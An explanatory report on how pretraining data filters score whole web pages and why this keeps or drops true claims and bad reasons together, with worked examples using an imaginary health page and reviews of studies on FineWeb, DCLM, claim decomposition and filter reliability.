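# Claim-level and document-level reliability in language model pretraining data

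## What does it mean for a document to be only partly reliable?

Language models, which are programs that predict text, get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, in which they read an enormous amount of writing, mostly web pages. Document-level reliability is a single verdict on a whole page, while claim-level reliability is a separate verdict on each statement and each step of argument in it. These verdicts often differ because many web pages support true statements with bad reasons. Developers mostly filter whole pages, so they keep or discard the true statements and the bad reasons together. Researchers have rarely varied the truth of a claim and the quality of its reasons separately, so much of the evidence on what models learn from such pages is indirect.

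### Pretraining and the next-token loss

Before training, software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads the tokens in order and, at every position, gives a probability to each token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss:

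L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the tokens before it in the document, and p is the probability the model gave. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss, and if it gave 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. The first word of a page counts too, because developers usually put a special marker at the start of each document so that the model has something to predict from, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. The formula has no term for whether a statement is true or an argument is sound.

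*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open model assembled its training data, starting from 252.6 billion crawled documents. Simple rules and the removal of duplicates reduced these to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion web pages went into the final mix, supplying 76.1% of its 5.93 trillion tokens. A classifier gave each page a single quality score. The developers dropped low-scoring pages whole and allowed the best ones to be repeated up to seven times. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses a smaller mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. From one source, its developers kept only pages with an educational score of at least 3, which were about a quarter of that source's pages. Some steps in the Olmo 3 pipeline remove parts of a page, but they target things like repeated boilerplate.

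Written out, a filter of this kind multiplies everything in a document by one number:

L = −Σ_d v_d Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

The weight v_d is 0 for a page that the filter drops, 1 for a page that it keeps, and more than 1 for a page that the developers repeat. Every sentence on a page shares that page's weight. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives a more general form of the loss, with a separate weight for every token, and notes that these weights are usually all 1. Equal weighting was still the norm when *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2026) proposed an alternative. Exceptions include *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which masked the loss on single tokens. Usually, though, a bad "because" clause has the same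 weight in training as the true claim before it.

Words that are weighted equally can still add very different amounts to the loss. Helm and colleagues give the example of a phrase from *One Hundred Years of Solitude* in which "inspired" added 8.75 to the loss and the "by" after it added 0.20. The amount depends on how surprising the words are, whether or not they are true. A bogus reason therefore adds little if the model has already been trained on it many times, and a lot if it is new.

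### Claims, justifications and the four cases

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. A justification is the reasoning a text gives for a claim. A mixed document combines sound claims with false claims or unsound justifications.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument in this strict sense can never have a false conclusion. However, web pages seldom use deductive arguments. They support claims with studies, mechanisms, anecdotes and authorities. A looser standard is more useful for such text, under which a justification is sound if its reasons are true and support the claim well, given what people could know at the time. Good evidence can then lead to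 a false conclusion, so a claim can be true or false whether its justification is sound or unsound.

| Conclusion | Justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | Exercise lowers the risk of heart disease, because it lowers blood pressure. |
| True | Unsound | Exercise lowers the risk of heart disease, because sweat flushes toxins from the blood. |
| False | Sound | All swans are white, because every swan that anyone in Europe had seen was white. |
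| False | Unsound | This drug cures the disease in people, because it killed the virus in a dish. |

The case in the second row is difficult for data cleaning because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A filter that removed every claim supported by a bad argument would also remove many true claims, while a filter that checked only conclusions would keep bad arguments that have true conclusions.

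A justification can also fail because the reason it gives is false, or because the reason is true but doesn't really support the claim. Fact-checking is much better suited to catching the first problem than the second.

### A health page with eight statements

An imaginary page about exercise makes eight statements. Six are sound: exercise lowers the risk of heart disease, it lowers blood pressure, it helps people sleep, brisk walking counts as moderate exercise, health agencies recommend at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, and beginners should build up slowly. The last two are bad reasons for believing the claim about heart disease. One is that sweat flushes toxins from the blood, though the liver and kidneys do that. The other is that the writer's uncle exercised and lived to 95.

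Suppose a filter scored the page by its share of sound statements (real quality filters compute their scores differently). The page would score 6/8 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter keeps the page and the model trains on both bogus reasons. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes the page, including its six sound statements. No threshold can remove only the bogus reasons, because the filter keeps or removes the whole page. If each statement is 15 tokens long, the page contributes 120 terms to the loss, and 30 of them come from the bogus reasons. If the page scores well enough that the developers repeat it seven times, the model trains on each bogus reason seven times.

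The loss also depends on order, because each probability is conditional on the earlier text. Two pages containing the same two statements can therefore reinforce different steps between them. When a page reads "exercise lowers the risk of heart disease because sweat flushes toxins from the blood", training raises the probability of the false reason after the true claim. If the writer puts the toxins first and concludes that exercise protects the heart, training raises the probability of a true conclusion after a false premise.

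### Splitting a text into claims

Fact-checking researchers have a standard method for checking the individual claims in a text, which *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) calls "decompose-then-verify". *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford, uses a typical version. The researchers split a text into sentences and had a language model break each sentence into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. A second model estimated the probability that a reference document supported each claim, and marked the claim as supported if the probability was above 50%. The text's score is the share of its claims that are supported, calculated the same way as the 6/8 above.

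*FactReasoner* (2025) instructs its splitting model to reproduce false statements faithfully, replace pronouns with names so that each statement stands alone, and add nothing that the paragraph does not explicitly contain. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) likewise requires that a checker can judge an atomic claim without the surrounding text. This makes checking manageable, but it removes the relations between statements that make up an argument. The atomicity check in *CREDENCE* (2026) even treats adverbial clauses, which include "because" clauses, as a sign that a claim needs more splitting.

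On the health page, a splitter turns the sentence about sweat into "exercise lowers the risk of heart disease" and "sweat flushes toxins from the blood". A decent checker will catch the second. The argument from one relative, the uncle, is harder to catch because he may well have exercised and lived to 95, and a checker with access to the family records would have to mark that statement as supported. The page then has seven true statements out of eight, a score of 0.875, and passes even the threshold of 0.8 with that argument still in it.

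The number of claims also depends on how the text is split. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which different splitting methods produced averages of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. Splitting the anecdote about the uncle into two true claims (he exercised, he lived to 95) would raise the health page's score to 8/9, or about 0.89.

Liu and colleagues offer a partial fix. They attach context to a claim as qualifiers, which can include causes. The toxin story could then be attached to the exercise claim as a part that the checker marks wrong separately, leaving one of the two units supported. Their scores correlate at about 0.9 with human scores, but this was measured on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Biographies contain few arguments, so it is hard to tell how well the method would handle reasons.

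More direct evidence shows that a checker can miss a false connection between true statements. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model break each into events, and rebuilt the text with the events in a different order. In one example, Mike's violence comes first and Amy's break-up and outing with John come later. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event still matches the source. They then measured how often an evaluator scored the faithful text above the altered one, where 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect. FactScore, the best-known decompose-then-verify method, got 50.45. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole text, did best with 64.23.

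The second number is probably out of date, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and current ones are far stronger. A stronger model would not change FactScore's result, because a method that checks each statement separately does not take their order into account. However, the test concerns the order of events in stories, and a bad reason for a medical claim is a related but different problem.

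The Missci dataset comes closer to the health page. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) describes it as containing 208 inaccurate health claims that misrepresent scientific publications. Each argument has exactly one accurate premise and needs at least one fallacious premise to reach its conclusion. For example, someone might conclude that a treatment works in people because a study found an effect in cell cultures. A checker can look for the wrong conclusion in these arguments, but the health page's conclusion is right, so its faulty step produces no false statement to find.

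Fact-checkers still have no agreed test for that step, even in their own output. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works and found that automated systems routinely justify their verdicts without any stated criterion for when a justification is correct. They propose that the evidence must entail the justification.

### Valid and invalid conclusions from base models

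If the loss does not depend on whether an argument holds, a model fresh from pretraining might produce good and bad arguments equally easily. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue for something close to this in *Position*. They discuss base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions and answer correctly. They argue that pretraining optimises for purely statistical plausibility, meaning the likeliest continuation of the text so far, and that when a base model writes a valid conclusion, its validity is a by-product.

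They base their argument on two circuits, small mechanisms that other researchers have found inside language models. One picks out the name that a passage has not yet repeated. The other copies what followed a word earlier, so if "Harry Potter" has appeared, it follows a new "Harry" with "Potter". If a model with only these two circuits receives the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", the first circuit picks "Sam" because "Ann" has appeared twice, and the second adds "made dinner", which followed "Sam" before. This conclusion is valid. If the middle sentence is instead "Sam made dinner", the same circuits produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, since Sam might have made dinner anyway.

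To see whether real models behave this way, Chan and colleagues combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of actions, which gave 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 of the invalid form. They ran these through 13 open base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and counted how often the output began with exactly the words that the two circuits would produce. Most of the models gave those words for most prompts of both kinds. A few did not, notably a small Gemma 3 model, which often gave different words on the invalid prompts. These were mostly near misses, such as using the wrong tense or confusing lunch with dinner, and Chan and colleagues count them as further support. That seems a little generous, because it means that both matches and mismatches support the thesis.

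Chan and colleagues argue that careful selection of training text does not make a base model aim at correctness, because good textbooks contain bad reasoning on purpose. In one open pretraining corpus, they found a passage demonstrating a common mistake about supply and demand, and another showing how a student might get a probability problem wrong. They concede that the line between base models and later ones is blurry, since developers often mix instructions and worked answers into pretraining data, but they say nobody deliberately keeps the faulty reasoning out. Textbooks also complicate the idea of a mixed document, because a page that sets out a bad argument in order to correct it would rate as less reliable under a simple count of false statements.

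The paper establishes that a correct conclusion from a base model is weak evidence that the model can track validity, and that a fallacious one is weak evidence that it cannot. Its case for indifference to validity is much less convincing. Someone who writes "If A, then B. B. Therefore," nearly always writes "A" next, so even a model that can tell valid arguments from invalid ones should finish the sentence that way. But attention to validity can also improve prediction. In a proof or a worked solution, the next line usually does follow from the earlier ones, so a model that can work out what follows will have a lower loss on such text. How much plausible continuations differ from valid ones therefore depends on the training data.

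Chan and colleagues also inferred the mechanism from the outputs of the 13 models, without tracing the two circuits inside them, and they tested only one pair of templates. They did not vary the training data, so their experiment does not show whether a model trained on fewer pages like the one about exercise would complete the invalid prompts differently.

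## What do quality filters measure when they score a whole document?

A quality filter computes a number from a page's text and compares it with a threshold. The common filters measure whether the text looks like clean prose, resembles a source that the developers trust, or would suit a classroom. These qualities are probably related to truth, since people who write carefully often check their facts too, but none of these filters checks whether a statement is true. A few newer schemes include a separate score for correctness or logic. In one of them, raters agree least on correctness. In another, the developers calculate a score for logic but don't seem to use it to choose pages.

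### Surface rules

The filters that need the least computation score a page's raw text with a simple statistic, such as the number of words, and developers pick a cut-off for it. Many later projects have copied the rules behind Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2021. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists these rules beside its own looser versions. Under the Gopher rules, a page needed between 50 and 100,000 words, averaging 3 to 10 characters each, and at least two stop words (very common words like "the" and "of"). It failed if more than 30% of its lines were duplicates, or if its most frequent two-word phrase made up more than 20% of its characters.

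Thresholds like these can come from trial and error. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe choosing thresholds this way for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text. They calculated more than 50 statistics for two versions of the same 2013 crawl, one of which they already knew to be worse for training, and looked for statistics that separated the two, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained small models on text filtered with each rule and kept three that clearly raised benchmark scores. These rules drop a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end with punctuation, if duplicated lines hold 10% or more of its characters, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

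Surface rules make many mistakes, for reasons that have little to do with whether a document's claims are true. Li and colleagues found that a rule based on the share of letters in a text removes good pages full of formulas. The traditional thresholds would have kept 32.6% of their 39.1 billion documents, while their own thresholds kept 87.3%.

The imaginary health page, with its six sound statements and two bad reasons, would pass easily. It has 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words, and its bad reasons are normally punctuated, ordinary sentences. If the writer replaced the story about sweat and toxins with a true explanation of the same length, these statistics would hardly change.

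### Perplexity under a reference model

A perplexity filter uses a reference model, which the developers have trained on text they trust. The score is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p_ref(x_t | x_<t) )

where T is the number of tokens in the page and p_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to each one. This is the next-token loss again, averaged over the page and then exponentiated. If the reference model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token 0.01, the perplexity would be 100. A low number means that the page is easy to predict for a model trained on the trusted text.

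CC-100, an earlier web dataset, includes only text that had low perplexity under an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia, according to Penedo and colleagues. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words just before it, so it cannot represent whether a reason supports a claim made two sentences earlier.

Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) write in *propella-1* that "fluent nonsense scores well" under these filters, while code, conversation and technical writing score badly. Perplexity can also favour a familiar false claim over an unfamiliar true one. For example, the true sentence "Exercise increases nitric oxide production in the endothelium" uses rarer words, so it would probably have a higher perplexity than the false "Sweat flushes toxins from the blood", which uses common words in a common order.

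### Classifiers trained on trusted text

Another kind of filter is a classifier that separates trusted text from random web pages. OpenAI used one for GPT-3 in 2020. According to Penedo and colleagues, the trusted examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked to in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, net upvotes). Part of the trusted set was therefore chosen by modest popularity on Reddit, as a proxy for quality. The GPT-3 filter had no hard threshold. It selected pages at random with a preference for high scores, so a low-scoring page still had a small chance of being kept.

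Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the standard recipe:

1. Take equal numbers of trusted documents, labelled 1, and random web pages, labelled 0.
2. Turn each document x into an embedding e(x), a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Fit a classifier that outputs a score between 0 and 1.
4. Score the whole crawl and keep the top fraction k of pages.

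With logistic regression, which they used, the score is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e(x) + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that trusted documents score close to 1 and random pages close to 0. A classifier that did this as well as possible would output

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Here p_HQ(x) is how probable the document is in the trusted, "high-quality" set, and p_LQ(x) is how probable it is among random web pages. A document that is three times as probable in the trusted set scores 0.75.

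The labels record only where a document came from, so a wrong answer in the trusted set gets a 1 and an excellent page in the random sample gets a 0. Truth can affect the score only if true statements are more common in one set than in the other and the embedding captures the difference.

The choice of trusted set therefore matters a great deal. The developers of DCLM, a widely used dataset of 3.6 trillion tokens, used two sources, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025). One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training assistants, and the other was ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. After removing duplicates and applying surface rules, the developers kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes the result as a filter for "instruction-dense" documents.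 Such a filter is likely to select friendly, confident explanations, which can be wrong.

Classifiers can also learn unintended differences between the two sets. Nait Saada and colleagues found that when they used OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers, as the trusted set, the classifier scored shorter pages higher because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages. The bias persisted when they restricted the length of the OpenOrca examples and disappeared only when they also changed the lengths of the random pages.

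### Higher benchmark scores without better imitation

The usual rationale for these classifiers is that developers would train on the trusted text itself if they had enough, and that the filter finds similar web pages. If so, a model trained on the filtered pages should get better at predicting the trusted text. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters and five different trusted sets. They gradually made the filter stricter, measuring at each step the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and their next-token loss on the trusted set.

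Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter, although with a set of maths pages it dipped at the strictest setting. But the loss fell at first and then rose for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself. With two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

The classifier gives a document a high score if it is common in the trusted set and rare on the web, so it favours whatever is most distinctive about the trusted set. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the trusted set is exam-style explanation and half is casual chat, while the web is 1% exam-style explanation and 99% chat. The exam-style pages score 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 0.98, and the chat scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about 0.34. A filter that keeps the top 1% of the web therefore keeps only the exam-style pages. A model trained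 on them predicts exam-style text well and chat badly. Because chat is half of the trusted set, the model's average loss on that set can go up, even though it does better on a science exam.

More generally, let r(x) be the ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x), and let τ be the lowest ratio that gets a page through the filter. The kept pages then have the distribution

p_kept(x) ∝ p_LQ(x) = p_HQ(x) / r(x), for r(x) ≥ τ

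and zero otherwise. The filter therefore reproduces only part of the trusted set. Everything in that set with a ratio below τ gets a weight of zero, however much the developers trusted it.

To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, the loss on the top group kept falling while the loss on the bottom group rose sharply. The top group was the most useful for the benchmark. Fine-tuning a larger model on it improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, while using the same number of tokens from the whole set did not. They also tried a method that does aim to reproduce the trusted set as a whole. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, this method gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but a worse benchmark result.

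The paper reports as one of its main results that filtered data can beat trusted data even when trusted data is plentiful, with an accuracy of 53.8% against 50.1%. To get enough trusted data, the experiment used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web as a new trusted set. The filtered data was the top 1% of the web as ranked by a second classifier trained on that set. The experiment therefore compares a strict filter with a loose one, both applied to web pages, and doesn't show that filtered web text is better than a library of real textbooks would be.

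They also asked whether the score behaves like a measure of quality at all. Their criterion, which they call data-conditioning, is that cleaner data should produce a model that does at least as well on dirty data as a model trained on the dirty data:

L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

Here L is the loss, D_dirty is the dirty dataset, and θ_clean and θ_dirty are the two trained models. When they created dirty data by shuffling the tokens in some documents, the criterion mostly held. When they used classifier scores to decide what was clean, it did not. When they divided the web into bands by score, bands in the middle did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. They conclude that the score mainly tracks style and subject matter. The criterion is demanding, though, because a dataset can be useful without making a model better at predicting dirty data.

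The models were small, and most of the results come from one benchmark. Still, the results make it hard to treat a benchmark gain as evidence that the pages a filter keeps are truer or better argued. A page stating that exercise protects the heart helps a model answer a multiple-choice question about exercise, even if the page gives a bad reason, such as that sweat removes toxins.

### Scores distilled from a language model's ratings

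Instead of choosing a trusted source, developers can ask a language model to rate pages directly. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. They had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding a point for each criterion that a page met:

- **First point:** the page has some basic information on educational topics, even if it includes advertisements.
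- **Second point:** it deals with matters pertinent to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
- **Third point:** it is coherent, is "appropriate for educational use" and introduces concepts from school curricula.
- **Fourth point:** it resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with a clear style and substantial content.
- **Fifth point:** it is outstanding for teaching at school level, with detailed reasoning and thorough insights.

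To cover all of FineWeb with much less compute, they then trained a second model to imitate these ratings from each page's embedding. They rounded its output to a whole number and kept pages with at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. On pages held back from training, the second model's decisions matched Llama 3's with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pages that Llama 3 rated at least 3, with recall, the share of pages rated at least 3 by Llama 3 that the second model accepted. The 82% therefore measures how well the second model copies Llama 3.

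Filtering raised the scores of a model with 1.71 billion parameters from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, the collection of science questions that includes ARC-Easy. Some of the gain probably comes from subject matter, since the filter strongly favoured pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel.

None of the five criteria mentions accuracy. A capable rater might still consider it, because a page full of errors isn't appropriate for teaching, but the prompt doesn't require it. The smaller model then has to reproduce any such judgement from an embedding, which probably captures topic and style much better than it captures one false sentence.

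The health page would plausibly get a 3. It earns two points for giving basic health information and staying on the subject, and a third for being coherent and covering exercise and the heart, which are on most school curricula. At eight sentences, it falls well short of a textbook chapter. It just passes, with both bad reasons included. A stricter rater who noticed the toxin story might withhold the third point, and the page would fail. If the writer deleted the two bad reasons, the page would probably still get a 3, so the score would hardly reflect the improvement.

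### Schemes with several scores

Idahl and colleagues argue that a single score mixes up different kinds of quality. A legal analysis, for example, can contain a lot of reasoning and still get a low score for educational value. Their alternative, propella-1, is a family of small language models that label each page with 18 properties. They used it to examine Nemotron-CC, a dataset whose developers had already sorted pages into five quality tiers, and found pages in the "high" tier that were mostly marketing or contained very little information.

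Essential-Web and CuraWeb also label pages in several ways, the first with 12 categories and the second with nine scores. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 13 specific criteria and an overall score. In all four projects, the developers had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the labels. For each project, the table lists the closest equivalents to a score for truth and a score for argument.

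| Scheme | Truth | Argument | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| propella-1, by Idahl and colleagues | No separate property; "questionable information" is one sign of poor content quality | Reasoning indicators, from "none" to "analytical" | 0.779 with Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over 17 properties |
| DataMan, by Peng and colleagues | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Over 95% between GPT-4 and a majority of human raters, on 20 documents |
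| Essential-Web, by Hojel and colleagues | Technical correctness | Reasoning depth | Kappa of 0.52 for correctness and 0.67 for reasoning depth |
| CuraWeb, by Li and colleagues | No separate score; "factually adequate" appears under Knowledge | Coherence, Logicality and Reasoning, each 0 to 3 | None given for the scores |

### Scores for accuracy and correctness

Peng and colleagues derived their criteria by collecting documents with extremely high or extremely low perplexity and asking GPT-4 why each was so hard or so easy to predict. They refined the answers into a list that includes accuracy, coherence, originality and topic focus. Accuracy is therefore on the list because GPT-4 connected it with how predictable a text is. The word can also refer to either true statements or correct wording, so a high accuracy rating isn't by itself evidence that the facts on a page are right.

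The agreement of over 95% comes from an easy test. Peng and colleagues chose ten clearly good documents and ten clearly bad ones, which most rating methods should be able to separate. They acknowledge that this validation is subjective and hope that others will develop a more rigorous one. They trained a small model on 35,700 rated documents, and it matched GPT-4's ratings nearly 80% of the time, averaged across the criteria. For their best language model, they selected pages with an overall score of 5, so a page's accuracy rating affected its selection only by influencing that score.

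Essential-Web has a more explicit category, technical correctness, which Hojel and colleagues place in a group of labels that measure a document's rigour and intended audience. In their overview, they explain technical correctness only as "correctness" and reasoning depth as "thinking steps". A rater can answer "indeterminate" if the page gives too little context to judge.

They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

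κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of pages on which two raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. For the model that labelled their training data, kappa for technical correctness was 0.52 on random pages and 0.51 on pages about science and technology. These were the lowest scores among its 12 categories on both sets. Kappa for a page's broad subject was 0.88. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that the raters agreed on 76% of pages. The measure is also lenient, because each rater could give up to two labels and one match counted as agreement.

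The raters in this comparison were all language models from 2024, so current models would probably do better. But even raters that agreed perfectly could all accept the same false claims, and a popular health myth is a likely example. Correctness is also harder to judge than topic. A page's topic is clear from its vocabulary, but judging its correctness requires knowing the facts and combining many statements into one label. The right label for the health page isn't obvious.

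Hojel and colleagues built a medical filter that selected scientific documents that show reasoning and are labeled technically correct. They took a model already trained on DCLM's web text, continued its training on the selected pages, and tested it on the medical questions in MMLU. It scored 29.5%, within the margin of error of the 31.0% it scored when they continued training on DCLM text instead. When they also required a high score from the DCLM classifier, the result rose to 39.2%. The medical filter also selected for subject and type of document, so these results don't isolate the effect of correctness. But they suggest that filtering with a style classifier like DCLM's can affect a benchmark score more than filtering by a correctness label.

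### Scores for reasoning and logic

Idahl and colleagues say their reasoning property measures the "presence and quality" of reasoning, but the detailed criteria are mostly about presence. A page is "analytical" if it has arguments with several steps, "explanatory" if it explains how or why something works, and "basic reasoning" if it has simple connections or one-step justifications. As a shortcut, raters can count words like "because", "therefore" and "hence", and should rate a page at least "explanatory" if it has five or more per thousand tokens.

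Suppose the health page introduces each of its two bad reasons with "because" and contains no other such words. Two in 120 tokens is 16.7 per thousand, more than three times the threshold. The page would plausibly be labeled "explanatory" by the shortcut, or "basic reasoning" if the rater noticed that each justification has only one step. If the writer deleted both bad reasons, the page would mostly list facts, and its label would probably drop to "minimal". A developer who selected pages for reasoning would then prefer the version with the bad reasons. The property is useful for tasks such as finding proofs and worked solutions, but a high value shows only that a page gives reasons, not that the reasons are good.

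Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with another language model rather than with people, and that they have not yet tested whether filtering with their labels produces better models.

CuraWeb's Logicality score comes much closer to measuring whether the reasons are good. Li and colleagues define a 0 as a text with "contradictions, unclear causality, fallacies, or unsupported claims", and they require well-supported claims and no fallacies for a 3. The health page would plausibly get a 1, which is for a text that is basically consistent but weakened by flaws or insufficient support. It could still do well on Coherence, which measures whether ideas are in a sensible order with smooth transitions.

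Logicality may still partly measure good writing. Across the pages that Li and colleagues labelled, it correlated more strongly with the score for spelling, grammar and style (0.66) than with the score for reasoning (0.56). Careful writers may argue better, but a rater could also mistake polished writing for logic.

The score seems to play no part in choosing pages. The introduction to the CuraWeb paper mentions logic as an aspect of writing quality, but the method sections describe a filter that uses writing, coherence, completeness and safety. A later step adds up the scores for knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning, and drops pages that total 1 or less. If the health page got 1, 2, 2 and 1, its total would be 6. A 0 for reasoning, which the rubric reserves for pages with no reasoning or fundamental errors, would lower the total to 5, and this step would still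 keep the page. When Li and colleagues looked at what their model-based filter had rejected, the main cause was broken text, such as garbled characters and sentence fragments, "rather than issues related to factual correctness or opinion quality".

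## Do these filters remove false claims and bad arguments?

None of the common filters checks facts, but they probably remove some false claims by removing badly written pages. The few direct tests on fluent text, however, found almost no effect. A rebuilt version of one filter scored unreliable news about as highly as reliable news, and newer filters did not separate error-filled text from clean text of the same kind. Language models used to look for errors do somewhat better, but the ones tested so far fell well short of human annotators.

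### Reliable and unreliable news outlets

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's published description. The rebuilt filter used only the words and short phrases in each text. Its intended job was to separate trusted text from random web pages, and it did this with 91.7% accuracy on text held back from training.

They then took a list of news outlets with ratings for factual reliability and scored 9,900 articles from highly rated outlets and 7,700 from poorly rated ones. If the filter favoured factual writing, the first group should have scored higher. They compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

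D = max_s | F_reliable(s) − F_unreliable(s) |

Here F(s) is the share of a group's articles that score s or less. The p-value was 0.085, meaning a gap at least this large would appear 8.5% of the time if the two groups had the same distribution. Gururangan and colleagues therefore reported no difference.

The sample was large enough that its size doesn't explain this result. With 17,600 articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a D of only about 0.02. Whatever threshold a developer had set, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by at most about two percentage points.

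The ratings apply to whole outlets rather than individual articles or claims. An outlet with a poor rating still publishes accurate football scores, and one with a good rating sometimes makes mistakes. This would shrink the gap in pass rates even for a perfect filter, but probably not to two points. Suppose 30% of articles from unreliable outlets contained a serious falsehood, compared with 5% from reliable ones. A filter that rejected exactly those articles would pass 70% of articles from unreliable outlets and 95% from reliable ones, a gap of 25 points.

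The most likely explanation is that the trusted examples included a lot of news. In an open copy of WebText, the trusted set of pages linked on Reddit, the most common sites were mostly large British and American news outlets. An article written like a news report therefore resembles the trusted set whether or not its facts are right.

Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam whose graders give some credit for how well a writer develops and supports a position. This is the closest their study comes to testing whether the filter favors good arguments. The graders' marks and the filter's scores had a correlation of 0.12, so the marks accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in the scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group tended to contain personal stories, and they scored much lower than essays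 on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

### Fluent text with known defects

The GPT-3 filter dates from 2020, and developers have since moved on to other methods. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer pipelines (sequences of filters) on generated text and code that reads normally but is often wrong. Three annotators examined a sample of 322 documents and marked a document as defective if it contained a false factual claim, broken logic, or code that misused or invented a programming function. By majority vote, 219 documents (68.0%) were defective. One was a fluent report of a baseball game involving a team that doesn't exist.

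The annotators found broken logic in 62.7% of the 158 prose documents and fabricated facts in 41.8%. Of the 110 documents with a defect, only about 66 contained a fabricated fact, so a checker that looked only for fabricated facts would have passed the other 44 or so.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the full collection and several kinds of real text through rebuilt versions of public pipelines. The three prose pipelines were those behind FineWeb, DCLM and C4 (a 2019 web dataset filtered with simple rules). The table gives the share of each kind of text that passed.

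| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prose, about 70% of it defective | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The fairest comparison is with technical documentation, because most of the generated prose is written in that style. The C4 pipeline passed about half of each, and the FineWeb pipeline passed much more of the generated prose than of the real documentation. One of the Gopher rules, which rejects pages where too many "words" are only numbers or symbols, removed most of the generated prose that the pipelines rejected. It removed an even larger share of the real documentation. The DCLM pipeline rejected nearly everything, including 98.8% of the pages already in FineWeb, so its 0.1% pass rate does not show that it detected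 errors.

The pass rates for unfiltered web pages are harder to compare because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. If all the pages that passed were in English, about 31% of the English pages passed the FineWeb pipeline and 54% passed C4's. Under that assumption, the generated prose passed less often than ordinary English web pages under FineWeb and about as often under C4.

The results for code are clearer. The pipeline used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, passed 93.6% of the generated code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Filtering reduced the share of audited code documents that were defective from 66.5% to 65.2%.

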